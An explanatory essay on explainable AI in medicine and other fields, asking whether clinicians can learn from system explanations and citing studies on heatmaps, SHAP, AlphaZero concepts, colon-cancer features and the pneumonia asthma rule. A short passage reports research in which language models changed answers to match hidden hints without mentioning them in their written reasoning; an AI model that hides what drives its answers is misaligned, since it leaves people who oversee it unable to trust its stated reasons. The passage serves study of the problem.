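# Learning from explainable machine learning in high-risk decision support, and why responsibility stays with humans

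## Decision support, explanations and learning

A decision support system is software that gives a recommendation or prediction to a person who then makes the final decision. Radiologists use such systems to read mammograms, flag bleeding in the brain and find small growths in the lung. In aviation, researchers have tested systems that mark nearby aircraft for the pilot. Most of these systems rely on machine learning, in which the software finds statistical patterns in many past examples and applies them to new ones, rather than following rules written by a programmer. The resulting predictions can be very accurate, in some tasks more accurate than those of experts. But they are sometimes wrong, and the patterns behind them are usually too complex for users to follow. Explainable AI is research that tries to make the outputs understandable, typically by showing something next to them, such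 as a coloured overlay or a list of factors.

Jourdan (2024), in *From Assistance to Empowerment*, a dissertation on medicine and aviation, starts from the fact that in both fields a human keeps responsibility for the final decision. Jourdan wanted explanations to do more than help that person with the current case, and tested with radiologists outlining brain tumours whether people can learn from the system and get better at the work themselves. This learning matters for responsibility because someone who answers for a decision needs enough skill to recognise bad advice. If working with the system erodes that skill, the person's signature on the report provides less assurance than it appears to.

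### One scan, start to finish

Suppose a 61-year-old man has a chest CT scan. Software resizes the images, standardises their pixel values and passes them through a trained network. When the radiologist opens the scan, she sees a box around a nine-millimetre nodule (a small round growth) in the right lung, the words "82% likelihood of malignancy", and a warm-coloured patch over the nodule. The percentage is the system's output, and the patch is an explanation, which here means information provided with an output to make it understandable.

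She still has to decide. The edge of the nodule looks smooth to her, which makes cancer less likely, but the man's thirty years of smoking raise the risk. She finds a scan from eight months earlier that shows the nodule at nearly the same size. So she goes against the system, recommends another scan in six months instead of a biopsy, and signs the report.

If the nodule turns out to be cancer, people will ask her why she set aside an 82% warning. If she had ordered the biopsy and it had collapsed the lung of a man with a harmless nodule, they would have asked why she followed the warning.

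### Responsible, accountable, liable

When people ask who is responsible, they may be asking about responsibility, accountability or liability. *Responsibility* means being the proper person to praise, blame or ask for reasons. It covers both fault for past events and duties for future ones, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* points out, so the radiologist was responsible for the scan before she had opened it. Bovens (2007), in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability*, defines *accountability* as a relationship in which an actor has to explain and justify her conduct to a forum, such as a hospital review board, which can question her, pass judgement and bring consequences. *Liability* is a legal duty to compensate for harm.

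These do not always occur together in practice. Novelli, Taddeo and Floridi (2023), in *Accountability in artificial intelligence*, note that under strict liability the law can hold a person to account who did nothing morally wrong, and that a person can be morally responsible without having to answer to anyone in particular. The radiologist might be blameless but still have to explain herself to the board, while the hospital's insurer pays. Radiologists disagree about who should be responsible for errors involving AI. Of the 18 interviewed for *From resistance to reliance*, nine were willing to take full responsibility, four would place it with the developers, and four were unsure.

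### What an explanation can look like

The patch over the nodule is a heatmap, or saliency map. *Explainable artificial intelligence in medical imaging* (Durak, Aktas and colleagues, 2026), a review for practising doctors, describes heatmaps as the most widely used kind of explanation in radiology. One common method, Grad-CAM, works backward from the predicted class ("malignant") to a late layer of the network and estimates which regions of the image contributed most to the score. The radiologist learns where the score came from, but not whether it depended on the nodule's edge, density or size.

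A list of influential factors is more specific. For example, a toy system might use two facts, nodule size and smoking history. Its output is 10% with neither fact, which is the average for all patients, 30% with size alone, 20% with smoking alone, and 60% with both. Size adds 20 points when added first and 40 when added after smoking, so its fair share is the average, 30. Smoking adds 10 points when added first and 30 when added after size, so its share is 20. The shares sum to the 50-point difference between 10% and 60%. SHAP, a popular method based on game theory, applies this idea to systems with many factors. In this example, the radiologist would see "size +30, smoking +20".

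Other displays work by comparison. The screen might show three past nodules that resemble the new one, each with its biopsy result. This is close to how radiologists already reason, though Durak and colleagues advise them to check that the stored cases represent their own patients. A "counterfactual" explanation shows what would change the system's answer. For example, the screen might show a mammogram that the system rated high-risk, along with an image of the same breast with a smaller, smoother lump, which it would have rated low-risk.

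A general description covers the model as a whole, not a particular patient. It may include the fact that the developers trained the model on mammograms from one manufacturer's machines and that its accuracy falls on images from others. It may also include how often a visual feature, such as a spiky edge, moves the score towards "malignant". This gives the radiologist reasons to trust or doubt the model, but it doesn't explain why this man's nodule scored 82%.

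Explanations now also include written reasons generated by language models, such as "The irregular margin and the position in the upper lobe favour malignancy." These read more like a colleague's remarks than other kinds of explanation do. Durak and colleagues warn that such text may be a rationalisation after the fact, giving plausible reasoning that the software did not use to reach its answer.

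Unlike the other explanations, confidence displays give no reason for the prediction. Even a plain percentage is easy to misread, because it is only the model's score for "malignant", which can be high when the model is wrong. An uncertainty estimate is an attempt to measure how far to rely on the prediction. One way to produce it is to train several networks separately and compare their scores. If five networks give the nodule scores of 78, 80, 82, 84 and 86%, the average is 82%. Scores of 55, 74, 88, 95 and 98% have the same average, but their wider spread is a warning that the case may be unlike those in the training data. That warning might well prompt the radiologist to take a second look, but it cannot teach her what to look for.

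When a display gives a reason, it gives a reason for the model's *output*, which may not be a reason to believe anything about the patient. Durak and colleagues describe models for collapsed lung that relied on the chest drains doctors insert to treat the condition. A heatmap highlighting the drain would be highly faithful, meaning that it describes what actually produced the output, but medically absurd. The opposite failure is harder to notice, because a heatmap can highlight exactly the area a radiologist would expect and still have little to do with the model's computation. The review describes a well-known experiment in which Adebayo and colleagues progressively randomised the learned parameters of networks, and several heatmap methods still produced similar pictures. A person hoping to learn from these explanations would learn something true about a bad model from the drain heatmap,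 and the unfaithful heatmap would mostly confirm what she already thought.

### Deciding better, knowing the system, knowing the field

Explanations can improve three things. The first is *assisted performance*, which is how well the radiologist decides while the advice is on her screen. The second is her understanding of the system, including her ability to predict its outputs and her knowledge of where it tends to fail. The third is her knowledge of lung nodules. Only the third is the learning at issue, and the evidence for it has to come from her *unaided skill*, which is how well she decides with the system switched off.

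*Machine Explanations and Human Understanding* (Chen, Feng and colleagues, 2022) puts some of this in formal terms. Let *f* be the true mapping from scans to diagnoses and *g* the model's mapping from scans to outputs, so that the model is in error wherever *f* and *g* differ. A person has her own approximation of *f* (her medical knowledge), of *g* (her idea of how the model behaves) and of where they differ (her sense of when the model is wrong). Chen and colleagues reviewed 32 papers that had tested explanations on people, and found that the most common way to measure someone's grasp of *f* was to score the final answers she gave while she could see the model's prediction. This measures assisted performance, which on a yes-or-no question does not separate medical knowledge from skill at spotting the model's errors, since anyone who knows that a "yes" is wrong knows that the answer is "no".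 Someone who copied every output would also score exactly as well as the model.

Their main theoretical result is also relevant to learning. Explanations mostly derive from *g*, so they can help a person without domain knowledge understand *g* better, but not *f* or the gap between the two. For example, a radiologist who sees the heatmap on the chest drain concludes at once that the model has gone wrong, because she knows what drains are for, while a layman sees a coloured patch on a tube. It is less clear how much this proves about learning, because the main analysis treats the person's knowledge as fixed and looks at one case at a time. It does not settle whether an expert who sees hundreds of explained cases would end up knowing more medicine.

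Even researchers who take learning seriously often mean learning about the system. In *Towards a Learner-Centered Explainable AI*, Kawakami, Guerdan and colleagues (2022) propose that designers first decide what users should be able to do, then how to measure it, and then what explanation to build. That order seems right. Their example is a tool that scores calls to a child-welfare hotline. They sketch exercises in which call screeners guess the tool's score, or practise weighing it against their own judgement, with immediate feedback. A screener might get very good at guessing the score without learning anything new about which children are in danger.

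### A test that would show learning

Educational research has had to make the same distinction. In *Distinguishing performance gains from learning when using generative AI*, Yan, Greiff and colleagues (2025) reserve "learning" for lasting changes that a person can apply independently, and "performance" for how well a person does during the task, often with support. They criticize the field for confusing the two. A meta-analysis of 69 studies, intended to measure the effect of chatbots on student learning, reported a large gain in academic performance, much of which probably reflects success on the immediate task.

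Assisted performance can improve without any learning. In an invented example, a radiologist reads 100 scans alone and gets 70 right, then reads 100 comparable scans with the system and gets 85 right. She accepts a correct output on 18 scans she would have misread, and gives way to a wrong one on 3 she would have read correctly (70 + 18 − 3 = 85). Those 3 errors are *overreliance*, which a rising average hides. When the hospital switches the system off and gives her 100 new scans, she again gets 70 right. She scored 15 points higher with the system, yet her *learning gain*, the rise in unaided skill from before to after, is zero. The patients in the second batch were better off, but she is no better able than before to notice when the system is wrong.

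Performance with AI help and later performance without it can move in opposite directions. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026) summarises a trial by Bastani and colleagues with roughly 1,000 high-school mathematics students. Students with unrestricted access to the language model GPT-4 did 48% better than the control group during practice, but 17% worse on a later exam without it.

A proper test therefore consists of an unaided pre-test, a period of practice with the system, and an unaided post-test. The post-test needs new cases, because participants may remember the answers to the old ones. In *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?* (2026), participants kept some of their advantage after the assistant was removed, but the follow-up questions concerned the same task and came immediately after it, so the paper calls this "carry over" rather than learning. The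 correct answers must also come from outside the system, such as from biopsies. Otherwise a radiologist who has only learned to imitate the system will pass.

Evaluations should also include a delayed test, since people forget. Contractor and Reyes (2026), in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, had undergraduates study an unfamiliar topic and write an essay with or without AI, then tested them unaided immediately and again a week later. Access to AI raised scores, and a smaller gain remained after a week. The gain lasted for students who had used the AI as a tutor but faded for those who had let it write for them. AI assistance can therefore improve results on a delayed test. However, a week is short for a skill a doctor needs over a career, and *Verification Learning Theory* (2026) calls for testing judgements months after practice, on topics the practice did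 not include.

Last come the comparison groups. Reading a few hundred scans is practice in itself, and would improve some readers with no system in the room. To credit the explanation, researchers need one group that practises without advice and another that gets the advice with no explanation, and all groups must receive the same feedback on their answers. Invented results might look like this, in per cent correct:

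| Group | Unaided, before | During practice | Unaided, after | Unaided, three months later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No advice | 70 | 71 | 73 | 72 |
| Advice only | 70 | 85 | 74 | 72 |
| Advice with explanation | 70 | 86 | 79 | 77 |

The learning gains are 3, 4 and 9 points. Of the 9 points, 3 come from practice alone, 1 from the advice and 5 from the explanation, and those 5 remain after three months. If the study had recorded only the practice scores, the explanation's benefit would have appeared to be 1 point. If the explanations had been wrong, the last group's score might have dropped to 66. This would be *false learning*, in which people pick up mistaken beliefs or habits from the system and their unaided skill falls.

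Real results would be much noisier. For a radiologist whose true accuracy is 70%, chance alone typically shifts the score on a 100-scan test by about 4.6 points in either direction (one standard error). A 5-point gain by one radiologist is therefore very weak evidence of improvement, and researchers need to test many radiologists to distinguish such a gain from chance.

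## The case that explanations can teach their users

Sara Jourdan (who previously published as Ellenrieder) and Peter Buxmann, who worked together at the Technical University of Darmstadt, are among the researchers who expect real systems to produce gains like the invented ones in that table. Much earlier research on people who work with AI had focused on what they could lose, such as the habit of checking advice and, in time, the skill to check it. Jourdan accepts that these risks are real, but argues that designers can do more than guard against them.

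Machine learning does not depend on rules written by people, so it can pick out patterns that doctors have never noticed. If a pattern is real and a display shows a doctor where to find it, she may be able to look for it herself next time. Educational research gives some reason to expect this. Jourdan cites 1988 work by Brown and Kane, which found that learners are better at transferring a new problem-solving strategy to new problems when its demonstration comes with an explanation. A post-test on new scans also measures that kind of transfer.

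Ordinary work also provides plenty of practice. A radiologist who gets advice with explanations on 40 scans a day would see 9,000 explained cases in a year of 225 working days, far more than a course could offer. Human teachers are scarce. Spitzer, Kühl and colleagues (2024), in *Transferring Domain Knowledge with (X)AI-Based Learning Systems*, point out that novices in high-stakes fields need hands-on guidance from experts, which is slow and expensive. Software is easy to copy, and Jourdan suggests that many countries could share systems that teach.

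The argument is weakest where it moves from classrooms to software. A teacher explains the subject, whereas a system's explanations, as Chen and colleagues pointed out, derive mostly from the model. Jourdan concedes the difference and leaves open whether statistical explanations can serve the same purpose as a teacher's. The optimists' best reply is probably that an accurate model agrees with the truth in most cases, so whatever drives its outputs will often matter in patients too, although the chest drain showed that this is not always so.

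### How a display might teach

Jourdan's account of learning starts with a theory of memory that goes back to Miller and was developed by Chase and Simon. In this theory, people group pieces of information into familiar units, or chunks, and learn by connecting new chunks to ones they already have. A trainee looking at a brain scan may notice a dark centre, a bright rim and a blurred area around them as separate things, while an experienced radiologist recognises a tumour with swelling around it. An explanation could help the trainee make that connection sooner.

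The simplest way an explanation can teach a clinician is by directing her attention. A heatmap marks one region of a large image. She compares that region with the tissue around it, and after doing this on enough scans, she notices what the marked regions have in common. She then has to look for that property on a scan with no marks. The heatmap shows her where to look but not which property of the region matters, so she also needs contrasting examples, including healthy tissue that looks similar.

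The doctor also can't learn from a marked region whether her own reading was any good. For that she needs feedback after she has made the reading. *Tell me more, tell me more* (Förster, Broder and colleagues, 2024) describes learning as a cycle in which a person starts with some knowledge, searches her memory for a way to solve the task, commits to an answer, and only then finds out whether and why it was right. When an AI system gives the feedback, its answer shows whether she was right and its explanation shows why. Most decision support gives its advice before the doctor has committed to an answer, so she has no attempt of her own to correct.

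Explanations do seem to help people learn. Förster and colleagues cite two experiments from 1996 in which informative guidance helped people correct their first decisions more than guidance that only suggested what to do. In their own online experiment, 573 participants matched Google Street View pictures to cities and received an AI system's answer after giving their own. Explanations improved learning among participants who knew less at the outset, and this effect was fully mediated by how informative they found the feedback. This fits the theory, since people who know less have more to learn, but it is less encouraging for anyone who hopes to teach specialists.

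A third possibility is that the user compares her own uncertainty with the machine's. In Jourdan's experiment, which found that radiologists could learn from the system, a display coloured each part of the image by the model's confidence: red for probable tumour, green for probable healthy tissue and yellow for doubt. One physician noticed that the yellow lay mostly in the swelling around the tumour, where the physician had also struggled to see the edge. The model's doubt seemed reasonable, but the physician still judged the area to be healthy and left it out of the outline.

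A doctor could learn from comparing her own confidence with the model's. If she is unsure and the model's confidence is also low, the image is probably hard, and she need not conclude that she lacks some knowledge. If she is unsure but the model's confidence is high, she may have missed a cue. If she is confident but the model's confidence is low, she may know something that the training data lacked or she may be overconfident, and only the true diagnosis can settle which.

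Jourdan's theory of learning also includes confidence. Following Hunt's 2003 work, Jourdan treats knowledge as something a person holds with more or less certainty, and only beliefs held with enough certainty guide action. A doctor who doubts a wrong diagnosis may hesitate to give it, while one who is sure of it will act on it repeatedly. This is a good reason to measure confidence, but not every rise in confidence should count as learning, since a person can become surer without becoming more accurate.

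Disagreement between a doctor and the system might also teach the doctor, by prompting her to reflect. Suppose she has called a nodule benign and the system rates it as probably malignant. To find out which of them is wrong, she has to look at the image again and put into words reasons she normally applies without thinking. A percentage alone gives her little to check, but an explanation that points to the nodule's edge lets her re-examine the edge, and she may find that she had not looked at it closely. Jourdan lists research by Abdel-Karim and colleagues on diagnostic work among the studies that suggest people can learn from AI systems.

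However, Förster and colleagues also cite work by Kayande and colleagues, who found that people accept a system's feedback more readily when their own understanding of the problem already resembles the system's model. A doctor may therefore be most inclined to dismiss the system when she has the most to learn from it.

### A tutor trained on experts' decisions

Spitzer and colleagues want to use these mechanisms in a tutor that is separate from everyday decision support. Much of what experts know is tacit, meaning that they can use it but can't fully put it into words. A quality inspector may spot a faulty part at a glance but struggle to explain to a newcomer how they recognized it. Because the inspector's past decisions contain that knowledge in some form, a system trained on them could show the newcomer example parts and highlight the areas that matter, without an expert present.

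Spitzer and colleagues built such a tutor for mammograms. They trained a network on expert labels from a public collection of 5,000 examinations, each read independently by two experts, and used Grad-CAM to produce a heatmap for each prediction. In each of ten rounds, a novice saw one image with cancer and one without, both correctly labelled, and then classified four other images without seeing the answers. Roughly half of the 249 participants also saw the heatmaps. Both groups improved, and the extra benefit of the heatmaps was small and statistically uncertain.

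This proposal is more modest than Jourdan's because a system trained on expert labels mainly passes on what experts already know, along with their mistakes. Spitzer and colleagues acknowledge that the labels may be biased and argue that having several readers per image reduces the bias. It is harder to say what the network adds, because the researchers used only images on which its prediction was correct and its heatmap matched the areas that the experts had marked. They could have shown novices the experts' marks on those images and left the network out. The tutor would be useful for new images that no expert has had time to mark, but nobody would have checked those heatmaps first.

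### Grandmasters learning from AlphaZero

The bolder claim is that people can learn things from a machine that no person knew. Chess is a good place to test this because programs have long played better than any human, and it is much easier to check who is right than in medicine. Google DeepMind's AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself, without studying human games. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) tried to extract ideas from AlphaZero and teach them to four of the world's best players.

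Their method treats a concept as a direction in the network's internal representation. For any chess position, a given layer of the network produces a long list of numbers. The researchers look for a vector *v* that satisfies a set of conditions marking out one kind of plan, and among all such vectors they choose the one with the smallest L1 norm, which is the sum of the absolute sizes of its entries:

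minimise ‖*v*‖₁, subject to the conditions for the concept.

This tends to leave many entries at zero, which removes what is irrelevant to the plan. They then keep only the concepts that are teachable and novel. A concept is teachable if another AI system with no prior grasp of it can learn and use it, and novel if it contains information present in AlphaZero's games but missing from human ones. Finally, they pick positions that show the concept clearly and turn them into puzzles, with AlphaZero's move as the solution.

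They also tested whether directions of this kind affect play. When they pushed the network's internal state towards a familiar, human-labelled theme, it could solve more puzzles on that theme. This is better evidence of faithfulness than a plausible-looking heatmap, although it concerns known themes and not the newly discovered ones.

The players were Vladimir Kramnik, Dommaraju Gukesh, Hou Yifan and Maxime Vachier-Lagrave. Each first solved puzzles for three or four concepts without help, four puzzles per concept. Next they studied the same puzzles alongside AlphaZero's move and the main lines it had calculated. Then they solved new puzzles on the same concepts, again without help. Schut and colleagues give the scores as percentages, which correspond to the following numbers of puzzles:

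| Grandmaster | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 (0%) | 5 of 12 (42%) |
| 2 | 4 of 12 (33%) | 7 of 12 (58%) |
| 3 | 3 of 12 (25%) | 5 of 12 (42%) |
| 4 | 6 of 16 (38%) | 7 of 16 (44%) |

All four improved, though the last by only one puzzle. Their combined score rose from 13 of 52 to 24 of 52, an increase that would seldom occur by chance alone.

For example, in one opening position a grandmaster put the bishop on e3, a natural square for it. AlphaZero first moved the bishop to g5, which provoked Black into advancing a pawn to attack it, and only then retreated to e3. This apparently wasteful detour leaves a weakness near Black's king, which in one line justifies giving up White's queen. After studying the calculations, the grandmaster called the move "clever". The grandmaster had found AlphaZero's plan in none of four puzzles on the same concept before the lesson, and found it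 in two of four afterwards.

The experiment had no control group, so some of the rise in scores may come from practice or from an easier second set of puzzles. A player might also have picked up a tactic for the test, such as distrusting the natural move, without understanding the concept behind it. The test counted AlphaZero's move as the correct answer, which is a fair standard in chess but still measures agreement with the teacher. On one concept, which involved giving up material for space, a player found AlphaZero's move in a puzzle before the lesson but missed it in a different puzzle afterwards. But the scores may understate what some players learned, because in the final test they often mentioned AlphaZero's move in their comments and then chose a different one.

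The explanations in this study were only sequences of moves, so the grandmasters had to work out the idea behind each one themselves. Schut and colleagues chose them partly for their skill at this. A club player given the same moves might well have learned nothing.

### A feature of colon cancer

The clearest case in medicine comes from pathology. Wulczyn and colleagues trained a network to predict how long patients with colorectal cancer would survive, using microscope slides that nobody had annotated. In *Interpretable survival prediction for colorectal cancer using deep learning* (2021), they argued that a machine-learned feature could lead to discovery if people could identify it reliably and it predicted outcomes independently of what doctors already measured.

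*SARIFA and Lipid Metabolic Reprogramming in Prostate Cancer* (2026), a review, describes how researchers found the tumour adipose feature, which no pathologist had defined in advance. They grouped small patches of the slides by how similar the network's internal representations of them were, then looked at the group most strongly associated with a high predicted risk. They saw that the patches in this group had a pattern in common: small clusters of tumour cells lay next to fat, and the cells had lost some or most of their resemblance to normal tissue.

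In a follow-up study, pathologists learned to recognise the feature and scored it by eye, and their scores separated patients with better and worse survival. The study tested whether a feature from a machine still predicts survival when a person at a microscope does the scoring. Unlike the chess study, it did not measure how much people improved at a task they could already do. In one respect this is stronger evidence than the chess scores, because survival is a fact about the patients, and a pathologist cannot predict it correctly merely by agreeing with the model.

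Another group of researchers reported a very similar feature in the same year after looking at slides in the ordinary way, as *The SARIFA biomarker in the context of basic research of lipid-driven cancers* (2024) recounts. Their version requires at least five tumour cells in direct contact with fat cells, with no connective or inflamed tissue between them. *Converging deep learning and human-observed tumor-adipocyte interaction as a biomarker* (2024) compares the two and finds striking similarities. This makes the feature a weaker example of knowledge beyond human reach, but it also makes it more likely that the pathologists learned something true about cancer, since two groups found it separately, using different methods.

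Other machine-derived features may be harder to teach. *Predicting lymph node metastasis from primary tumor histology and clinicopathologic factors* (2023) grouped image patches in a similar way to study whether colorectal cancer had spread to the lymph nodes, and warns that a single group may contain such varied appearances that no precise definition fits them all. Tumour cells beside fat are easy to describe and point out, but a pathologist would have little to look for if nobody could define the pattern.

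### Telling sex from the retina

Ophthalmologists have never needed to work out a patient's sex from a photograph of the back of the eye, and until recently they didn't think it was possible. Then clinicians with no coding experience trained a model to do it on 84,743 photographs. *Predicting sex from retinal fundus photographs using automated deep learning* (2021) reports that the model was right 86.5% of the time on photographs from the same source and 78.6% of the time on photographs from a hospital elsewhere, although clinicians knew of no distinct differences to look for. The skill has no obvious use in a clinic, but it is a good way to test whether explanations can teach, because the experts start with no relevant knowledge and the correct answer is on record.

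Heatmaps on their own have not explained how the models do it. *Association between fundus sex index and hypertension, diabetes mellitus, and smoking* (2026) notes that the features responsible are still hard to identify, even with attention heatmaps. It compares this to chess and Go, where experts have to study a program's moves to work out the reasons for them. In *Artificial intelligence, explainability, and the scientific method*, Delavari, Ozturan and colleagues combined explanation methods with ordinary hypothesis testing. They turned what a model seemed to rely on into a claim about eyes that they could check on new data.

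*Leveraging AI to accelerate scientific discoveries*, a conference abstract on the work, lists the five claims that survived: male eyes have a longer network of blood vessels, with more nodes and more branches, vessels that cover more of the upper outer retina, and a darker area around the optic disc. The researchers then trained 26 ophthalmologists to identify these features. Before training, the ophthalmologists did no better than chance or than a group of 31 people without expertise. Delavari and colleagues report that the ophthalmologists' performance rose after training by a standardised effect of 2.63. Researchers conventionally call an effect of 0.8 large.

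The effect size of 2.63 expresses the rise in units of the spread in scores. If the spread was 4 percentage points, the rise would be about 10.5 points, from 50% to a little over 60%. The group clearly improved, but the effect size doesn't measure how often its members were right. Because they started at chance, the training did not just remind them of something they had learned before.

### From a lesson to a working day

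Studies of chess, pathology and the retina each provide evidence that experts can learn something a machine found first. Together they seem to refute the claim that machine-learned patterns are always beyond human understanding. Jourdan's hope is more ambitious because it concerns what happens to people as they work with such systems. None of these studies tested that, since their participants received lessons instead.

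The difference is partly that the researchers selected what to teach. Schut and colleagues discarded concepts that another AI system could not learn, and Delavari and colleagues taught features that had passed a test on new data. A radiologist on an ordinary shift gets whatever the system produces, including its errors, and her cases come in no helpful order. People also did most of the work of turning the model's output into something teachable. The pathologists and ophthalmologists learned features that researchers had already found, described and named, which is much closer to learning from a textbook than from a coloured patch on a scan.

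The grandmasters also got better feedback than the radiologist does. They saw AlphaZero's solution to every puzzle in the lesson. The radiologist who set aside the 82% warning will wait six months for the next scan, and by then another doctor may be reading it. She may never find out whether she was right in most of the 9,000 cases she reads in a year, so she may learn less from them than one would expect from their number.

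Learning from explanations may also take time. Kawakami and colleagues observe that research on explanations often aims to convey information instantly and with minimal effort from the user, while some kinds of learning may need longer engagement, or deliberate practice with feedback. The child-welfare hotline they studied had used its scoring tool since 2016, yet years later they found that its workers had little or no opportunity to learn about the tool. If long use does not even teach people how a system behaves, it would be rash to assume that it teaches them about their own field.

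The optimists could answer that hospitals can build lessons into the job. Software could withhold its advice until the radiologist has recorded her own reading, then show her the output and the explanation, and send her the biopsy result when it arrives. This would not be technically difficult. It would restore the order required by feedback theory and let her check both readings against the biopsy result. But it would also slow her down, and a hospital that bought the system to get through its scans faster might not want that.

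## The case that explanations teach little and reliance erodes skill

Sceptics would expect radiologists to learn little even if hospitals built lessons into the job, for three independent reasons. First, explanations describe the model, and what is true of the model may not be true of patients. Second, people barely read explanations. Third, people get worse at a task when they do less of it, however good the explanations are.

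### The asthma rule

*Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes a project from the mid-1990s that tried to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the others at home. On one set of records, neural networks were far more accurate than traditional methods. A less accurate method produced readable rules, including one that patients with asthma had a *lower* risk of dying. The rule described the records correctly, though any doctor would expect the opposite. Hospitals usually sent asthmatic patients straight to intensive care, and the treatment worked so well that they died less often than pneumonia patients in general.

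Some invented numbers show what a doctor might learn from such a rule. Suppose that 11% of pneumonia patients without asthma die. Of the asthmatic patients, 20% would die if doctors treated them at home, but they all go to intensive care, where 5% die. The records contain only the 5%. Many medical models add up scores on a log-odds scale, where a probability *p* becomes ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)). On that scale the effect of asthma is

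ln(0.05/0.95) − ln(0.11/0.89) ≈ −0.85,

which multiplies the odds of death by about 0.43. A display that read "asthma −0.85" would be completely faithful, since the model really did use that number. A junior doctor who took it for a fact about asthma would start sending people home to a 20% risk of death.

The asthma rule is harder to detect by testing than a reliance on chest drains. A model that relies on drains will fail on patients who have a collapsed lung but no drain yet, so a good test can expose the problem. The asthma rule would pass a test on new patients if their hospitals also gave asthmatic patients intensive care. The model correctly estimates how many asthmatic patients die under their usual care, but the doctor needs to know what would happen to this patient at home. Caruana (2022), in slides for a talk, says the pneumonia model is good for health insurers but needs repair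 before anyone uses it to decide on treatment.

Caruana and colleagues still favour explanations, because a readable method let people catch the rule. The 1990s project kept its neural networks away from patients mainly because nobody could tell what else they had learned. They might, for example, have rated pregnant women as low-risk for the same reason as asthmatic patients. Two decades later Caruana and colleagues used records of 14,199 pneumonia patients to build and test a model that people can read in full:

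log-odds of death = β₀ + Σ *f*ⱼ(*x*ⱼ) + Σ *f*ᵢⱼ(*x*ᵢ, *x*ⱼ)

Here β₀ is a baseline, each *f*ⱼ is a curve that shows how one factor, such as age, raises or lowers the risk, and each *f*ᵢⱼ does the same for a pair of factors. The model computes risk directly from these curves, so they describe it accurately. It was also slightly more accurate than a random forest, which is much harder to follow. The asthma rule appeared again, but this time an expert could see it on a graph and delete or redraw it.

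That is a good way to keep a bad rule away from patients, but it is less helpful for teaching. The people who caught the asthma rule already knew that asthma is dangerous, and they learned only about the records. The new graphs also gave a lower risk to patients with chronic lung disease or a history of chest pain, which the earlier project had not noticed. Caruana and colleagues suspect that early, aggressive treatment is again the cause, but only further investigation could settle it. They also cannot tell why the risk jumps at about age 67. Retirement and a change of health insurance may explain it, or it may be an accident of the data. Jourdan most hopes people can learn patterns that are new to everyone, but a doctor has no prior knowledge to check such patterns against.

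The argument is strongest against systems that predict patients' outcomes, because treatment changes those outcomes. It is weaker in diagnosis, where a biopsy can show what was in the lung before treatment. It barely applies to the ophthalmologists who learned to identify a patient's sex from the retina.

### Explanations that misdescribe the model

The asthma display at least represented its model accurately. The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argues that a simple explanation of a complex model must be wrong somewhere, because an explanation that matched the model in every case could replace it. If an explanation matches the model in 90% of cases, it is wrong about the other 10%, and a doctor can't tell which cases those are. Marzyeh Ghassemi and colleagues warn doctors against relying on current explanation methods for decisions about individual patients and recommend thorough testing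 of the system instead. Adebayo and colleagues found that some heatmaps hardly changed when they scrambled the networks behind them, which is a good reason to take both warnings seriously.

The written reasons that language models give raise the same doubt. In 2025, researchers at the AI company Anthropic put hints about the answer in test questions. The models often changed their answers to match the hints without mentioning them in their written reasoning, so someone who read only the reasoning would not have known that the hints had affected the answers.

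Rudin proposes using models that people can read in full, as Caruana and colleagues did. This is easier with 46 facts about a pneumonia patient than with the millions of points in a CT scan.

For some kinds of learning, though, faithfulness may not matter much. If a language model writes that an irregular margin favours malignancy, a student learns something true about nodules whether or not the model used the margin. The asthma score, by contrast, is faithful to the model but false as a lesson about the disease. A student who wants established knowledge needs true explanations, and a textbook would do as well. Faithfulness becomes essential when people hope to learn something that a model has found and no textbook contains, because an unfaithful explanation would mislead them about what the model found.

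### A few seconds per explanation

Even a true and faithful explanation is no use to someone who does not read it. In *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?*, Spillner, Ringe and colleagues (2025) set out to compare kinds of explanation and were surprised that many participants spent very little time on any of them.

Participants predicted online whether each of 15 university students in Portugal would graduate or drop out, using data such as grades, credits and debt. For each student, they chose an answer, saw the AI's suggestion, and then gave a final answer. The suggestion was right for 11 of the 15 students. One group got no explanation, while the others saw how much each factor had mattered, shown as coloured highlighting, a bar chart or text. The analysis covers 283 people, none of whom reported having a job that would make them experts on the subject.

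In 44.8% of cases, participants moved on in under five seconds. Later in the study, the researchers hid an instruction inside one explanation telling readers to choose the plainly wrong answer. Of the participants who had passed an ordinary attention check, 87% missed it.

Spillner and colleagues first took this to mean that almost nobody had made a serious effort, but they changed their minds for good reasons. The instruction was in the easiest task, where everyone's first answer was right and the AI agreed with it, so participants had little reason to read on. People who decided quickly were no less accurate than people who took longer, and overall accuracy rose from 65.5% before the suggestion to 72.3% after it. Participants seem to have read selectively, since they spent about half as long on suggestions that matched their first answer as on those that contradicted it.

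Optimists can reasonably reply that a radiologist who reads explanations only when she disagrees with the system reads the ones most likely to teach her something. If she disagreed in 10% of her 9,000 cases a year, she would still study 900 explanations, or about four every working day. But she would learn little from the other 8,100 cases, including some that she and the system both got wrong.

It is less clear what participants gained from the explanations they did read. When the AI contradicted them, they switched to its answer in 48% of the cases where it was right and 34% of those where it was wrong. Text and bar charts made people more likely to switch than no explanation did, but highlighting, which carried the same information, had no clear effect. Text was especially persuasive to people with no experience of AI. With a text explanation, 77% of them gave up a wrong answer for a correct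 suggestion, and 73% gave up a right answer for a wrong one. They apparently responded more to the presence of a written explanation than to its content.

All of these people were paid volunteers with nothing at stake, and nobody told them after each case whether they had been right. A radiologist who has to sign the report has more reason to read closely, but she also has a queue of scans. Every participant in the analysis answered before seeing the advice, and the longer they had spent on that first answer, the less likely they were to change it. Having doctors commit to a reading before they see the advice might therefore protect them from bad advice but also make them less willing to correct their own mistakes.

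### Colonoscopy without the AI

The argument about lost practice would hold even if explanations were true, faithful and carefully read. *Deskilling* is the loss of a skill because a system now does the work. *Ontological deskilling*, a paper on medical expertise, gives the usual account, in which doctors who delegate a task lose chances to repeat it, correct themselves and consolidate what they know.

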